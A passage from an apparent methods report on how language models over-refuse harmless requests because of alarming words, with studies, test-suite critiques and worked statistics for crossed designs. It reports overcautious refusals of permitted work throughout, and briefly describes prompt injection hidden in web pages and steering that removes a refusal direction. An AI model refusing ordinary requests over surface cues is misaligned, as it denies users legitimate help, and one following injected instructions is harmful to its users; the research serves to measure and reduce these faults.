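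A direction fitted to one set of prompts and words might not apply to others, so the researchers divided both the prompts and the words into four groups and tested each direction only on pairs where neither the prompt nor the word had been used to fit it. The harm word still moved the activations the same way in 95% of cases. Larger movements went with larger rises in refusal (a correlation of 0.65 after the researchers removed the average effects of each prompt and word).

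They also tested whether the direction influences refusal or merely accompanies it. They used steering, which means adding the direction to the model's activations or subtracting it from them. Adding it on unaltered prompts raised refusal by 4 to 39 points across the eight models. Subtracting it on prompts with an added harm word undid between 41% and 92% of the rise the word had caused. Random directions of the same size changed refusal by at most 2 points.

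It is less clear how a word produces this movement. Shi and colleagues concluded from two 2023 models that models attend too strongly to harmful words. In Qwen3.5-4B, Zhang and colleagues found no extra attention to the harm word at the point where the response begins. Later layers added most of the movement, after the model had read the word. Zhang's team examined only this model in such detail and used a different measure from Shi's, so both accounts could be right for the models they studied.

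### Scoring a whole vocabulary

A researcher can use this direction to score a word without generating any responses. Zhang and colleagues added each of 71,583 English words to 48 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B refused, and measured how far each word moved the activations along the direction. Sampling ten responses to every combination would have required more than 34 million responses. Zhang and colleagues call high-scoring words "feared", but the score is only an average movement in the activations. The word rankings from separate halves of the prompts were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.95.

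Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes had the highest scores. Standard examples of alarming words scored lower than one might expect, with "bomb" at the 97th percentile and "shoot" at the 91st. Only one of the ten highest-scoring words was on the researchers' own list of 99.

To test whether the table predicts behaviour, they chose 40 words from across its range and added them to 64 new prompts that Qwen3.5-4B refused about half the time. Refusal rose steadily with the score, and the refusal rate was 53 points higher with words from the top 1% of the table than with words from the bottom 1%. The table's ranking of the 40 words correlated at 0.92 with their actual effects. For the other seven models, each with its own table, the correlations ranged from 0.54 to 0.96.

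The researchers' own guesses did much worse. Before relying on the table, they had picked 24 words they expected to reassure a model, in six groups covering containment, authorisation, defence, education, fiction and professional work. No group measurably lowered refusal, and the containment words raised it by 7.5 points. Words from the low end of a vocabulary scan, of a kind the researchers had not thought to try, lowered refusal of harmless prompts by 30 points on average. A researcher who had controlled only for the 24 guesses would have concluded that reassuring words make no difference.

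In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 requests that security students had made to three AI models from 2024 while defending computer systems in a US competition. The models refused 21.8% of the requests in which students said they were authorised, and 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers rewrote the first group without that statement, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. The statement itself seems to have made the models more likely to refuse, though its purpose was to justify the request.

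A word's score also depends on the prompts used to measure it. Zhang and colleagues made a second table using 40 ordinary harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.32 with those in the original table. "Hack" fell from the 99th percentile to the 49th, and "shoot" from the 91st to the 25th. "Proteins" and "phytoplankton" scored high in the second table but had no effect on refusal. The second table's scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the 40 words' actual effects, compared with 0.92 for the original. An alarming word seems to matter most when a request is already close to being refused, so scores should be measured on requests like these.

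The table was better at finding the word to replace than at choosing its replacement. Using the table for both choices on harmless OR-Bench prompts lowered the refusal rate by 5 to 29 points. Replacing the same word with a random harmless synonym lowered it by 4 to 24 points, and the table's choice of synonym added only 2 to 8.

Percentage points can also hide how much a model depends on a cue. Llama-3.2-3B refused these prompts only 13% of the time before the swap, so its 5-point drop removed about two-fifths of its refusals. Qwen3.5-27B had refused 90% of the time, so its 29-point drop removed only about a third. Researchers comparing models should therefore report the starting rate as well as the change.

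### How training creates cues

Zhang and colleagues did not examine their models before safety training, so they could not say where the sensitivity to words came from. Other researchers have trained models and seen them begin to respond to surface cues.

Xue and colleagues tested whether a model trained to refuse harmful requests also refuses the harmless parts of those requests, such as "create a video" and "can you help me" in a request for help with a fake testimonial video. They had GPT-4o remove the harm from each training request and keep everything else, then checked that GPT-4o would answer the result. A Llama 3 model without safety training refused about 4% of these harmless remainders. After fine-tuning on refusals mixed with ordinary harmless instructions, it refused 71%. After fine-tuning on refusals alone, it refused all of them, but a model trained only to refuse may refuse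 anything.

Their rewording test is more informative. With the mixed training, the model refused 71% of close paraphrases of the remainders, 64% of versions that were allowed to drop one detail and 45% of versions that were allowed to drop several. We would expect this if the model refuses requests that resemble its training examples. But part of the effect must be more general, because in another test a model they had fine-tuned with ordinary harmless instructions also refused 96% of school maths problems.

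Xue and colleagues then replaced about 22,000 ordinary instructions with 248 harmless requests built from the remainders. Refusal of the maths problems fell to 1%, and refusal of alarming-sounding harmless requests fell from nearly 100% to 59%. Compliance with one set of harmful requests rose from 1% to 8%. They counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, so the figures are rough, but this doesn't explain the large drop in refusals of the maths problems.

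Reinforcement learning can also create cues. Liu and colleagues tracked a model through this stage and found that, in the first 40 steps, its refusal of harmful requests came to depend on the standard formatting around the user's message. Between steps 40 and 100, that dependence shrank while over-refusal kept rising, which they attribute to the model responding to alarming words. By then the model was receiving nearly the maximum reward, so training put little pressure on it to change. Another of their experiments supports the idea that words were responsible, though rising over-refusal alone doesn't prove it. Standard training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's refusal of harmless requests from 2% to 74%, but the rate reached only 29% when they added harmless examples containing the same words.

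The position of the stock phrase in the training refusals also affects how many safe questions a model answers. When Kim and Kim moved it from the start of each refusal to the end, their Llama model answered 60% of XSTest's safe questions instead of 39%.

A cue can also be a position in the text. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in material a model reads, such as a web page, so that the model follows them instead of its user's. Developers defend against this by fine-tuning models on labelled examples, in which the attack usually comes after the legitimate instructions. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, gave such models two harmless exam questions in one prompt. One defended Llama 3 model refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second. Without the defence, it refused 0.5% and 4%, respectively.

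Li and colleagues also studied single words that are common in attacks. They report that one such word raises refusal by 40 to 50 points, but only two of the products they tested, both separate filters that screen prompts, showed an increase that large. The fine-tuned chat models rose by 5 to 12 points or not at all. Even for the filters, the comparison was between different sets of prompts. A later test, which removed the words from the same prompts, gives a fairer estimate:

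| Filter | Blocked, ordinary harmless prompts | Blocked, harmless prompts with attack words | Blocked, same prompts without those words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

For ProtectAIv2, the words account for 30 of the 40 points. For LakeraGuard, they account for only 11 of 49, so something else about those prompts must have triggered it. A tester who made only the first comparison would have wrongly blamed the words for LakeraGuard's result.

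### How much of a model's refusal a cue explains

These findings may not carry over to the most capable models. The eight models that Zhang and colleagues tested are far smaller than the leading commercial systems, and none reasoned step by step before answering. All the prompts and words were in English. Researchers can add and replace words in a closed model's prompts, but they can't build a vocabulary table for the model without access to its activations.

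They also can't use another model's table, because the other seven tables had correlations of 0.36 to 0.76 with the one for Qwen3.5-4B. The closest match was from another Qwen model. Sixty words were in the top 1% of all eight tables, and these would be a reasonable starting list for a new model.

AI models also did most of the judging, and no person checked whether the swaps preserved a prompt's meaning. The refusal label differs from the one a user would apply, because it counts a response as a refusal if it declines at first and then complies, but not if it leaves out the important part without saying so.

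Even a well-measured cue may explain little of a model's behaviour. In the student competition, the models refused 30.5% of the requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. Campbell and colleagues call such vocabulary the dominant predictor of refusal. But the overall refusal rate was 12.2%, which implies that only about 5% of the requests contained these words. If the words had no effect, the overall rate would have been about 11.2%, one percentage point lower. Some of the difference between the 30.5% and 11.2% refusal rates probably isn't due to the words, since students who wrote "payload" were often doing different tasks from those who didn't.

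Campbell and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which requests the models had refused. A classifier given only whether a request contained alarming terms or a statement of authorisation had an AUC of 0.572, barely better than guessing. One that used embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as numbers, reached 0.827.

The internal direction also evidently reflects whole sentences, not just individual words. On XSTest, where safe and unsafe questions often share a word such as "kill", Zhang and colleagues could separate the two kinds by their position along the direction with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.998. A single word could still shift the models' responses, however.

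Campbell and colleagues conclude that models refuse requests that resemble harmful ones in meaning. Their evidence is also consistent with models responding to topic or style. An embedding reflects a request's subject, tone and apparent purpose at once, and these tend to vary together in requests collected from real use.

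## Varying harm and wording independently

Harmful requests usually sound harmful, so requests collected from real use can't show whether a model responds to the harm or to the wording. A researcher can separate the two by writing harmful and harmless requests, some of each in alarming words and some in plain words. Psychologists call this a crossed design. A dispute about whether babies prefer helpful characters shows what such a design can reveal and how a flawed version can mislead.

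### Do babies prefer helpers?

The psychologists Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom described the original experiment in *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007). Infants aged 6 and 10 months watched a wooden circle with eyes, the Climber, try twice to get up a steep hill and slide back. On its third attempt, either a Helper pushed it to the top from below or a Hinderer pushed it down from above. The infants saw both endings several times. When an experimenter then offered them both characters, most reached for the Helper. The psychologists concluded that infants judge individuals by how they treat others.

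The researchers had considered one surface cue, that the Helper always moved things upwards. In a control experiment, they replaced the Climber with a block that had no eyes and never moved by itself. Infants then chose the character that pushed the block up about as often as the one that pushed it down, so a liking for upward movement could not explain the original result.

But the infants had a second cue, because the Climber bounced up and down for several seconds after it reached the top and never after the Hinderer pushed it down. Scarf, Imuta and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, suspected that infants simply liked whichever character they had seen with the bouncing. They showed the scenes to three groups of 16 infants and changed only where the Climber bounced. When it bounced at the top, 12 infants chose the Helper. When it bounced at the bottom, after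 the Hinderer's push, 12 chose the Hinderer. When it bounced in both places, the infants split evenly. If they had been judging helpfulness, most infants in all three groups should have chosen the Helper.

Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, replied that Scarf's team had changed more than the bounce. The Climber's pupils were fixed in the original videos so that it always looked uphill, but they were loose in the new ones, so gravity often pointed them downhill. The new Climber also moved at an even speed, without seeming to struggle. Infants may not have realised that it wanted to reach the top, which would have left them no reason to see one character as helpful and the other as unhelpful.

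Hamlin tested this with separate groups of infants. Each group saw either one team's original videos or one of two new sets, which varied the bounce and the gaze.

| Videos | Climber bounced | Climber's gaze | Chose the Helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarf and colleagues | At the top | Loose | 12 of 16 |
| Scarf and colleagues | At the bottom | Loose | 4 of 16 |
| Scarf and colleagues | In both places | Loose | 8 of 16 |
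| 2007 videos, shown by Hamlin | At the top | Uphill | 20 of 24 |
| Scarf's videos, shown by Hamlin | At the top | Loose | 9 of 24 |
| Hamlin's new videos | Nowhere | Uphill | 19 of 25 |
| Hamlin's new videos | At the top | Loose | 12 of 25 |

Hamlin found that infants preferred the Helper when the Climber looked uphill, whether or not it bounced. This is good evidence that bouncing alone did not produce the 2007 result. However, Hamlin never tested the most informative combination, an uphill-looking Climber that bounced only after the Hinderer's push, where the two explanations predict opposite choices.

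In 2024, researchers from 37 laboratories published a much larger replication, *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*. They tested 1,018 infants and kept the data from 567. Only 49.34% chose the Helper, while 55.85% chose the character that pushed an inanimate object up rather than down. The researchers concluded that the preference is weaker than earlier studies suggested, develops later, or doesn't exist. The question is still open, though. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, 2026) found that 11-month-olds looked more at a puppet that returned a lost ball than at one that took it away. It also cites meta-analyses that still find an overall preference for helpful characters.

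Melanie Mitchell retells the dispute up to 2024 in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* as an example of the repeated, sceptical experimenting that AI evaluation lacks. An alarming word in a harmful request is like the bounce, which accompanied what the researchers cared about and could have produced the result by itself. Hamlin's objection applies to refusals too. A tester who rewrites a harmful request in plain words may make it so vague that it no longer asks for anything harmful. If the model then answers, the tester has learned nothing about how it responds to harm.

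### The four cells

For refusals, the crossed design has four cells. The harmless question in alarming words below comes from XSB, a test suite discussed later.

| | Alarming words | Plain words |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | A request for help strangling a person | A request for help with the same act that names no violence |
| **Harmless** | "How to strangle a tangled mess of Christmas lights?" | "How do I untangle my Christmas lights?" |

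A model that responds only to harm will refuse both requests in the top row and answer both in the bottom row. A model that responds only to alarming words will refuse both in the left column and answer both in the right. The two models behave the same way in the top-left and bottom-right cells, which are the only cells in an ordinary refusal test.

### Building the cells

The tester should build the cells from matched pairs of requests that ask for the same thing, one in alarming words and one in plain words. Otherwise, the cells may differ in more than wording. For example, if the alarming harmful requests are about murder and the plain ones are about tax fraud, a model may refuse fewer of the plain ones because the harm is milder.

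The wording of the harmful and harmless requests also needs to be equally alarming. Otherwise a model may refuse more of the harmful ones because their words are stronger. If a vocabulary table exists for the model, the tester can use it to match the words.

Harm is harder to change than wording, because changing it always means changing something else in the request. In the example above, the target changes from a person to a string of lights. If every harmful request in the set mentioned a person and no harmless one did, a model could sort them by the mention of a person alone. The tester can avoid this by changing the target in some requests, the purpose in others, and a stated fact in the rest.

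Judges who have not seen the model's responses should decide which requests are harmful. A judge who knows that the model refused a request may look harder for signs of harm in it. If the tester then moves that request to the harmful group, the refusal no longer counts as an over-refusal.

The judges should also say what each request asks for and how much damage a full answer could do. This guards against Hamlin's problem, since the two versions of a harmful request should get about the same rating. Ideally, no judge sees both versions, because comparing them would reveal the purpose of the test. If the judges consistently rate the plain versions as less harmful, the tester should rewrite those versions or require a larger difference in the model's refusals before counting it as evidence of a surface cue.

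The requests in all four cells should come from the same source, because a collection's style can become a cue. If the harmless requests with alarming wording come from a safety test and the harmless requests with plain wording come from a set of everyday instructions, the tester can't tell whether a difference in refusals is due to the wording or to the collection's style.

Finally, the requests must be difficult enough that the model refuses some and answers others. If it refuses all 200 harmful requests in alarming words and all 200 in plain words, wording may still affect it, but the requests were too clear-cut to show the effect. The tester then needs requests whose harm is less obvious or less severe, and the judges' ratings can help identify them.

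Finding difficult requests by running the model and keeping those it gets wrong distorts the result. A model will have a high refusal rate on a set of harmless prompts chosen because it refused them. The set will also contain an unusually large share of prompts that someone mislabelled as harmless, since a model is more likely to refuse those.

### A worked example

Suppose a tester has 200 prompts in each cell and gets these refusal rates. The numbers are invented.

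| | Alarming words | Plain words | Effect of wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| **Harmless** | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| **Effect of harm** | 0.66 | 0.78 | |

Harm raises the refusal rate by 0.66 among alarmingly worded requests and by 0.78 among plainly worded ones, an average of 0.72. Alarming wording raises the rate by 0.16 among harmful requests and by 0.28 among harmless ones, an average of 0.22. This model's refusals depend on both harm and wording, but more on harm.

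An ordinary test would compare only the harmful alarming requests with the harmless plain ones and find a difference of 0.96 − 0.02 = 0.94. This difference always equals the sum of the two average effects, here 0.72 for harm and 0.22 for wording, so the test can't show how large each effect is. If the 0.80 and the 0.30 in the table changed places, the average effect of harm would be 0.22 and that of wording 0.72. The model would then respond mainly to wording, but the ordinary test would still find a difference of 0.94.

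The averages also hide a practical difference between the effects of wording on harmless and harmful requests. Because of wording, the model refuses 30% of harmless requests that sound bad, which is a nuisance for users. It also answers 20% of harmful requests in plain words, but only 4% of those in alarming words. Plain wording therefore makes the model five times as likely to answer a harmful request, which is a more serious problem even though the difference in percentage points is smaller.

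To judge whether the 0.16 could be due to chance, the tester calculates its standard error, which is the typical size of the random variation in such a difference:

√(0.96 × 0.04 / 200 + 0.80 × 0.20 / 200) ≈ 0.03

The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, from 0.10 to 0.22, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With only 20 prompts per cell, the standard error would be about 0.10 and the interval would include zero.

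This formula treats the two groups of prompts as unrelated. With matched pairs, the tester can count the pairs in which the model's response changed. If the model refused only the alarming version in 34 pairs and only the plain version in 2, the difference is still 32 out of 200, or 0.16, but the standard error falls slightly, to 0.028. Pairing helps more when the model usually treats both versions alike.

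The 0.72 is the effect of everything that still distinguishes harmful from harmless requests once the tester has controlled for alarming words. That includes harm, but it may also include topic or resemblance to requests in the training data, because a crossed design rules out only the cues it varies.

### Percentages and odds

The wording effect is 0.16 among harmful requests and 0.28 among harmless ones, and the difference between them, −0.12, is the interaction. The model already refuses 80% of the harmful requests in plain words, so alarming words could add at most 20 percentage points there, compared with 98 among the harmless ones. The negative interaction therefore doesn't necessarily show that alarming words matter less when a request is harmful.

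Log-odds reduce this problem. The odds of refusal are the refusal rate divided by the rate of answering, so a refusal rate of 0.80 gives odds of 0.80 / 0.20 = 4. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They have no upper or lower limit, and they increase much more when the refusal rate rises from 98% to 99% than when it rises from 50% to 51%.

| Cell | Refusal rate | Odds | Log-odds |
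|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming | 0.96 | 24 | 3.18 |
| Harmful, plain | 0.80 | 4 | 1.39 |
| Harmless, alarming | 0.30 | 0.43 | −0.85 |
| Harmless, plain | 0.02 | 0.02 | −3.89 |

Alarming words multiply the odds of refusal by 6 among harmful requests and by 21 among harmless ones. In log-odds, the effects are 1.79 and 3.04, so the interaction is −1.25. The sign is the same as before, but the evidence is weaker. In percentages, the interaction has a standard error of 0.046 and a 95% interval from −0.21 to −0.03. In log-odds, the standard error is the square root of the sum of 1/count over the eight counts of refusals and answers, which is 0.66. The interval runs from −2.55 to 0.05, so it just includes zero. That interval is wide mainly because the model refused only 4 of the harmless plain requests and answered only 8 of the harmful alarming ones.

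The direction of an interaction can even depend on the scale. Suppose the model refused 14% of the harmless alarming requests instead of 30%. The wording effect would then be 12 percentage points among harmless requests, smaller than the 16 points among harmful ones. But alarming words would multiply the odds of refusal by 8 among harmless requests and only by 6 among harmful ones. A researcher using percentage points could report that wording matters more for harmful requests, while one using odds ratios could report that it matters less.

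Percentages are better for estimating how many users a cue will affect, while log-odds are better for testing whether the cue has the same effect on the model in both rows, because they account for how little a rate can fall near 0% or rise near 100%. The scale also changes how strong harm looks relative to wording. In the example, harm's average effect is 3.3 times that of wording in percentages, but 1.9 times in log-odds. A researcher should choose the scale before collecting data and publish all four rates, so that readers can calculate the effects on the other scale.

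Neither scale works when a cell's refusal rate is exactly 0% or 100%. The log-odds are then infinite, and a difference in percentages can't show an effect that would push the rate past that limit.

### When the cells are unequal

Existing datasets rarely have the same number of prompts in each cell, which can greatly exaggerate the apparent effect of wording. Suppose 90% of the alarming prompts in a dataset are harmful, compared with 10% of the plain ones. The model in the worked example would refuse 89% of the alarming prompts and 10% of the plain ones. A researcher who compared those two refusal rates would report a wording effect of nearly 80 points, although the average effect is only 22.

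Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, use a correction for a similar problem. They wanted to compare how often models refuse prompts about different groups of people, but some groups appear more often in toxic prompts. For each group, they calculated the refusal rate among toxic and benign prompts separately, and then combined the two using the same mix for every group. Applied to wording, the formula is:

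adjusted rate = P(refusal | wording, harmful) × P(harmful) + P(refusal | wording, harmless) × P(harmless)

With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the adjusted rates in the example are 0.63 for alarming words and 0.41 for plain ones, which recovers the difference of 0.22. In Al Hasan and Biswas's data, the correction was small, changing a group's refusal rate by at most 1.16 percentage points in Llama-3-8B and 2.16 in Teuken, a European model. The correction doesn't work if a cell is empty, because that cell has no rate to put into the formula.

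### How far existing test suites go

None of the best-known test suites for over-refusal was built to fill all four cells. XSTest comes close to filling two of them, because its paired safe and unsafe questions usually share the alarming word. But it has no plainly worded versions, so on the invented model above it could measure the 0.66 in the left column but none of the effects of wording. It has also become too easy. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama-3-70B, released in 2024, already answered nearly all of the safe questions properly.

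OR-Bench is much larger, with 80,000 harmless prompts in ten categories such as violence and privacy. Cui and colleagues had a language model write harmful requests and rewrite each into five harmless ones that other models might still refuse. For instance, a request about killing could become one about making a realistic prop knife for a play. They told the model to avoid words such as "legal" and "safe", which would have marked the requests as harmless. Three other models then voted on whether each rewritten prompt was harmless. Prompts voted harmful went into a separate set, which has 600 prompts in the published version.

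Drawing both sets from the same process reduces differences in style. But a rewritten prompt often has a different subject from the original, so the two aren't a matched pair. OR-Bench also has no plain versions of its prompts.

The labels are more of a problem. The three voting models were also among the 32 models tested. Cui and colleagues argue that the resulting bias is small because a model's ability to judge prompts is separate from its own safety training. That may be true, but it would be safer to use labels from people not involved in the test. When the voters rejected a prompt, a small Mistral model answered it, and the prompt still entered the harmless set if the voters rated the answer safe. A weak model may give a safe answer to a harmful request because it lacks the knowledge to give a dangerous one.

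Cui and colleagues checked the vote against expert labels. It accepted 96% of the harmless prompts and wrongly accepted 16% of the harmful ones. If a tenth of the prompts were harmful before the vote, about 1.8% of those that passed would be harmful. The share may be larger in OR-Bench-Hard-1K, a subset of about 1,000 prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models had refused. Models refuse harmful prompts more often, so this selection favours harmful prompts that passed the vote. If, for illustration, these were 20 times as likely to enter the subset as harmless ones, about 27% of the subset would be harmful. A model that refuses part of the hard subset may therefore sometimes be right.

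XSB, the suite in which Yuan and colleagues marked likely trigger words, follows XSTest more closely. Its 580 prompts, 340 safe and 240 unsafe, cover twelve types. For some types, the unsafe prompts are minimal edits of the safe ones, as when "strangle a tangled mess of Christmas lights" becomes "strangle a person". XSB therefore has good pairs of safe and unsafe prompts with alarming wording, but again no plainly worded versions. People rather than models judged the responses.

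XSB was still difficult enough in 2025 that refusal rates did not reach 0% or 100%. DeepSeek-R1 fully or partly refused 3.9% of the safe prompts and refused 81.3% of the unsafe ones. For Llama-3.3, the rates were 5.4% and 83.75%. For Qwen2-VL, a small model that also handles images, Yuan and colleagues give two conflicting rates for the safe prompts, 57.2% in the text and 27.4% in a table. The rates for the twelve types average about 26%, so the lower figure is probably correct.

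The multi-turn version, MS-XSB, has 30 scenarios, such as a language lesson or a story set in a magical world, each with 20 prompts. Yuan and colleagues consider every prompt safe within its scenario, though many would be unsafe without it. The context can therefore change whether a prompt is harmful while its wording stays the same, which is impossible when editing a single sentence.

Yuan and colleagues ran the prompts with and without context. A model that took the context into account should have refused more often without it. DeepSeek-Coder did, in some cases by more than 40 percentage points. The other three models generally gave full refusals about as often without context, or slightly less often, although they also gave fewer fully helpful answers. This suggests that context did little to prevent outright refusals in those models.

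However, the models may not have had enough context. They received the scenario only with the first prompt. After that, they received the new prompt and up to four of their own most recent responses. DeepSeek-R1's rate of full compliance fell from 70% over the first five turns to 56% over all twenty. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to a declining ability to keep track of context, but the rate may also have fallen because the input no longer included the scenario. A better test would repeat the scenario at every turn and have independent judges assess whether each scenario really makes its prompts harmless, since dangerous information can do the same damage whatever setting the user describes.

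| Suite | Cells it fills | Matching | Main weakness for this purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | Both alarming cells | Small edits | Too easy for newer models |
| OR-Bench | Both alarming cells | Same process, but not pairs | Models supplied the labels, and refusals selected the hard subset |
| XSB | Both alarming cells | Small edits for some types | Only 580 prompts across twelve types |
| MS-XSB | Both alarming cells, if judges label the prompts without context | Identical wording | Models saw the scenario only once |

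A researcher could fill the missing cells by writing a plain version of every prompt in XSTest or XSB and having judges recheck the harm labels. Many prompts would also need to be harder for current models.

### Current over-refusal rates

In May 2026, Al Hasan and Biswas published an audit of 21 models with downloadable weights. They measured how often each model refused harmless prompts and how often it produced harmful content in response to toxic ones. The table gives some of their results, which show how often models now reach the limits of these tests.

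| Model | OR-Bench: harmless prompts refused | OR-Bench: harmful content produced | XSTest: harmless prompts refused | XSTest: harmful content produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10.4% | 0.0% | 9.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.7% | 0.5% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.3% | 4.4% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.1% | 15.7% | 0.0% | 6.4% |
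| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 8.7% |

Qwen-2.5-72B made almost no errors on either suite, so neither suite can show whether wording still affects the model. Airavata, a model from India, refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench but only 1.6% of those in XSTest, so results from a single suite can be very misleading about how often a model over-refuses.

A researcher can't use the columns for harmful content to fill the harmful cells of a crossed design, because those cells need data on refusals. If a model responds to a harmful request with safe advice, Al Hasan and Biswas count that as safe compliance rather than as a refusal or harmful content. The two AI models that judged the responses also agreed much better about over-refusal than about harmful content.

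The audit's results also suggest that the names of some groups may act as alarming words, which a list of only violent words would miss. On ToxiGen, a collection of statements about different groups of people, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of the benign prompts overall but 16.3% of those about Jewish people. Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who said they were proud to be Jewish. A tester should therefore include group names when choosing words for the crossed design.

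Evidence is mixed on whether models that over-refuse are safer. Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing toxic prompts and refusing harmless ones across their 32 models. Al Hasan and Biswas found a correlation of −0.03 between over-refusal and producing harmful content. The difference may come partly from what they measured. A model that refuses readily will refuse more of both kinds of prompt, which raises the first correlation, but a model can also avoid producing harmful content without refusing, by giving a safe answer. The two teams also tested different models, and Cui and colleagues measured over-refusal on the hard subset, which they had selected using models' refusals.

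Al Hasan and Biswas tested no proprietary models, and the models they tested are well behind today's best. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe over-refusal as low or falling in their 2026 models. But over-refusal rates cover only harmless requests, so even a rate of zero would not show how many harmful requests a model answers when they are phrased in plain words.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) reports a pre-registered test of a small open model on harmful and harmless requests, with and without alarming words. The model refused 100% of harmful requests with either wording, but it refused 59% of harmless requests with alarming words and 8% without them. Kwon cautions that because both rates for harmful requests were 100%, comparing them can fail to detect an effect of wording but can't measure one. The harmless requests with alarming words all came from XSTest, and those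 without came from a collection of ordinary instructions. Kwon therefore treats the difference between the two harmless rates as an upper bound on the effect of wording, because part of it may be a response to XSTest's style.

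## Rewording, translating and restyling requests

A crossed design shows whether alarming words affect a model's refusals, and an invariance test shows whether any other feature of a request's form does. The tester rewrites a request without changing what it asks for, then checks whether the model makes the same decision. If the model responds to harm, its decision should stay the same, because helping would do the same damage however the request is written.

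The tester should compare decisions one request at a time, because an overall refusal rate can hide changes. If a model starts to refuse 10 requests after rewording and stops refusing 10 others, its refusal rate stays the same although 20 decisions have changed. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) measures the direction of such changes as (b − c) / (b + c), where b is the number of requests a model began to refuse and c is the number it stopped refusing. In the example the result is 0, which shows that the changes balance but not how many there were, so the tester should also report b and c.

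When Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reran identical prompts in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, between 1% and 4.3% of the refusal decisions changed, even with settings meant to make the output repeatable. A tester should therefore run the original wording twice and use the share of decisions that change as a baseline.

### From a synonym to an encoding

The table orders the usual changes roughly by size, using a harmless request with an alarming word.

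| Change | Example | What an unchanged decision suggests |
|---|---|---|
| None | "Tell me how to shoot a wedding at dusk." | |
| Synonym | "Tell me how to photograph a wedding at dusk." | The decision doesn't depend on "shoot" |
| Sentence structure | "How do I shoot a wedding at dusk?" | It doesn't depend on the request being a command |
| Tense | "How will I shoot a wedding at dusk?" | It doesn't depend on the time the verb refers to |
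| Style | "any tips 4 shooting a wedding at dusk?? thx" | It doesn't depend on formal or tidy writing |
| Language | The same question in French | It doesn't depend on English words |
| Encoding | The same question with lookalike symbols for some letters | It depends on the content the model recovers, not on the characters |

A larger change removes more of the original cues, so a decision that survives it is stronger evidence that the model isn't relying on them. But a larger change is also more likely to alter the request or make it unreadable to the model. A model that changes its decision when a request is encoded may not have understood it, an explanation that is much less plausible when the only change is a synonym. One rewrite can also change several cues at once. Translating the wedding question into French removes the alarming word "shoot" as well as the English, because the French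 verb for taking photographs has nothing to do with guns.

A model that passes every row may still be responding to the topic rather than the harm, because none of these changes alters the topic. A model that refuses anything about poison will do so in any language it can read. To rule that out, the tester needs harmless requests on the same topics.

### Three checks on the result

A change in refusals means little until the tester has ruled out some duller explanations.

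Rewording a request may change its meaning, so independent judges should rate the harm of both versions, as in a crossed design. Researchers often use an AI model as the judge, but it also makes mistakes. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, translated parts of harmful requests and had a model check that each version kept the original intent. The model rejected 270 of 3,355 prompts, including 24 of the 28 unaltered copyright requests in English. No copyright request reached the final analysis, and 14 of 17 requests about chemical or biological harm dropped out because the judge had returned no verdict on some versions. The screening therefore changed which harms the study covered. Including some pairs whose two versions are identical is an easy way to detect such mistakes.

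The model may also have misread the new version. Asking it to restate the request will reveal this, but the scoring needs to allow for small errors. Zhang, Xu and colleagues at first marked a restatement wrong if it got even one word wrong, and when they corrected this, 328 failures across two models became successes.

Without a comprehension check, a harmless reply from a confused model can look like a safe decision. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) examined replies that ten models gave to harmful requests in seven languages without calling a tool. Only 2% of the replies were harmful. But the smaller models' replies were refusals only 65.5% of the time in Lao and 54.1% in Haitian Creole, and these models were also the worst at identifying a request's purpose. Some of their harmless replies probably came from not understanding the request.

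A model can also understand a request without recognizing the harm in it. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tested assistants that process images or video from the user's point of view. The assistants refused 50.2% of the harmful requests whose danger they could identify when asked, and 24.4% of the rest. Most of the requests that one model, VITA-1.5, refused were ones whose danger it had failed to identify.

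The remaining check is a benign arm, a set of harmless requests that go through the same change as the harmful ones. These invented results show why it matters:

| Form of the request | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 95% | 5% | 90 points |
| Strange | 97% | 92% | 5 points |

In the strange form, the model has almost stopped telling harmful requests from harmless ones. A tester who sent only harmful requests would miss this and report that the model had become slightly safer. In the plain form, a refusal multiplies the odds that the request was harmful by 95/5, or 19. In the strange form it multiplies them by 97/92, or 1.05, so a refusal is almost no evidence that the request was harmful. With 100 requests in each group, the 5-point difference between the strange-form refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests has a standard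 error of about 3 points, and chance alone could have produced it.

### The benign arm in practice

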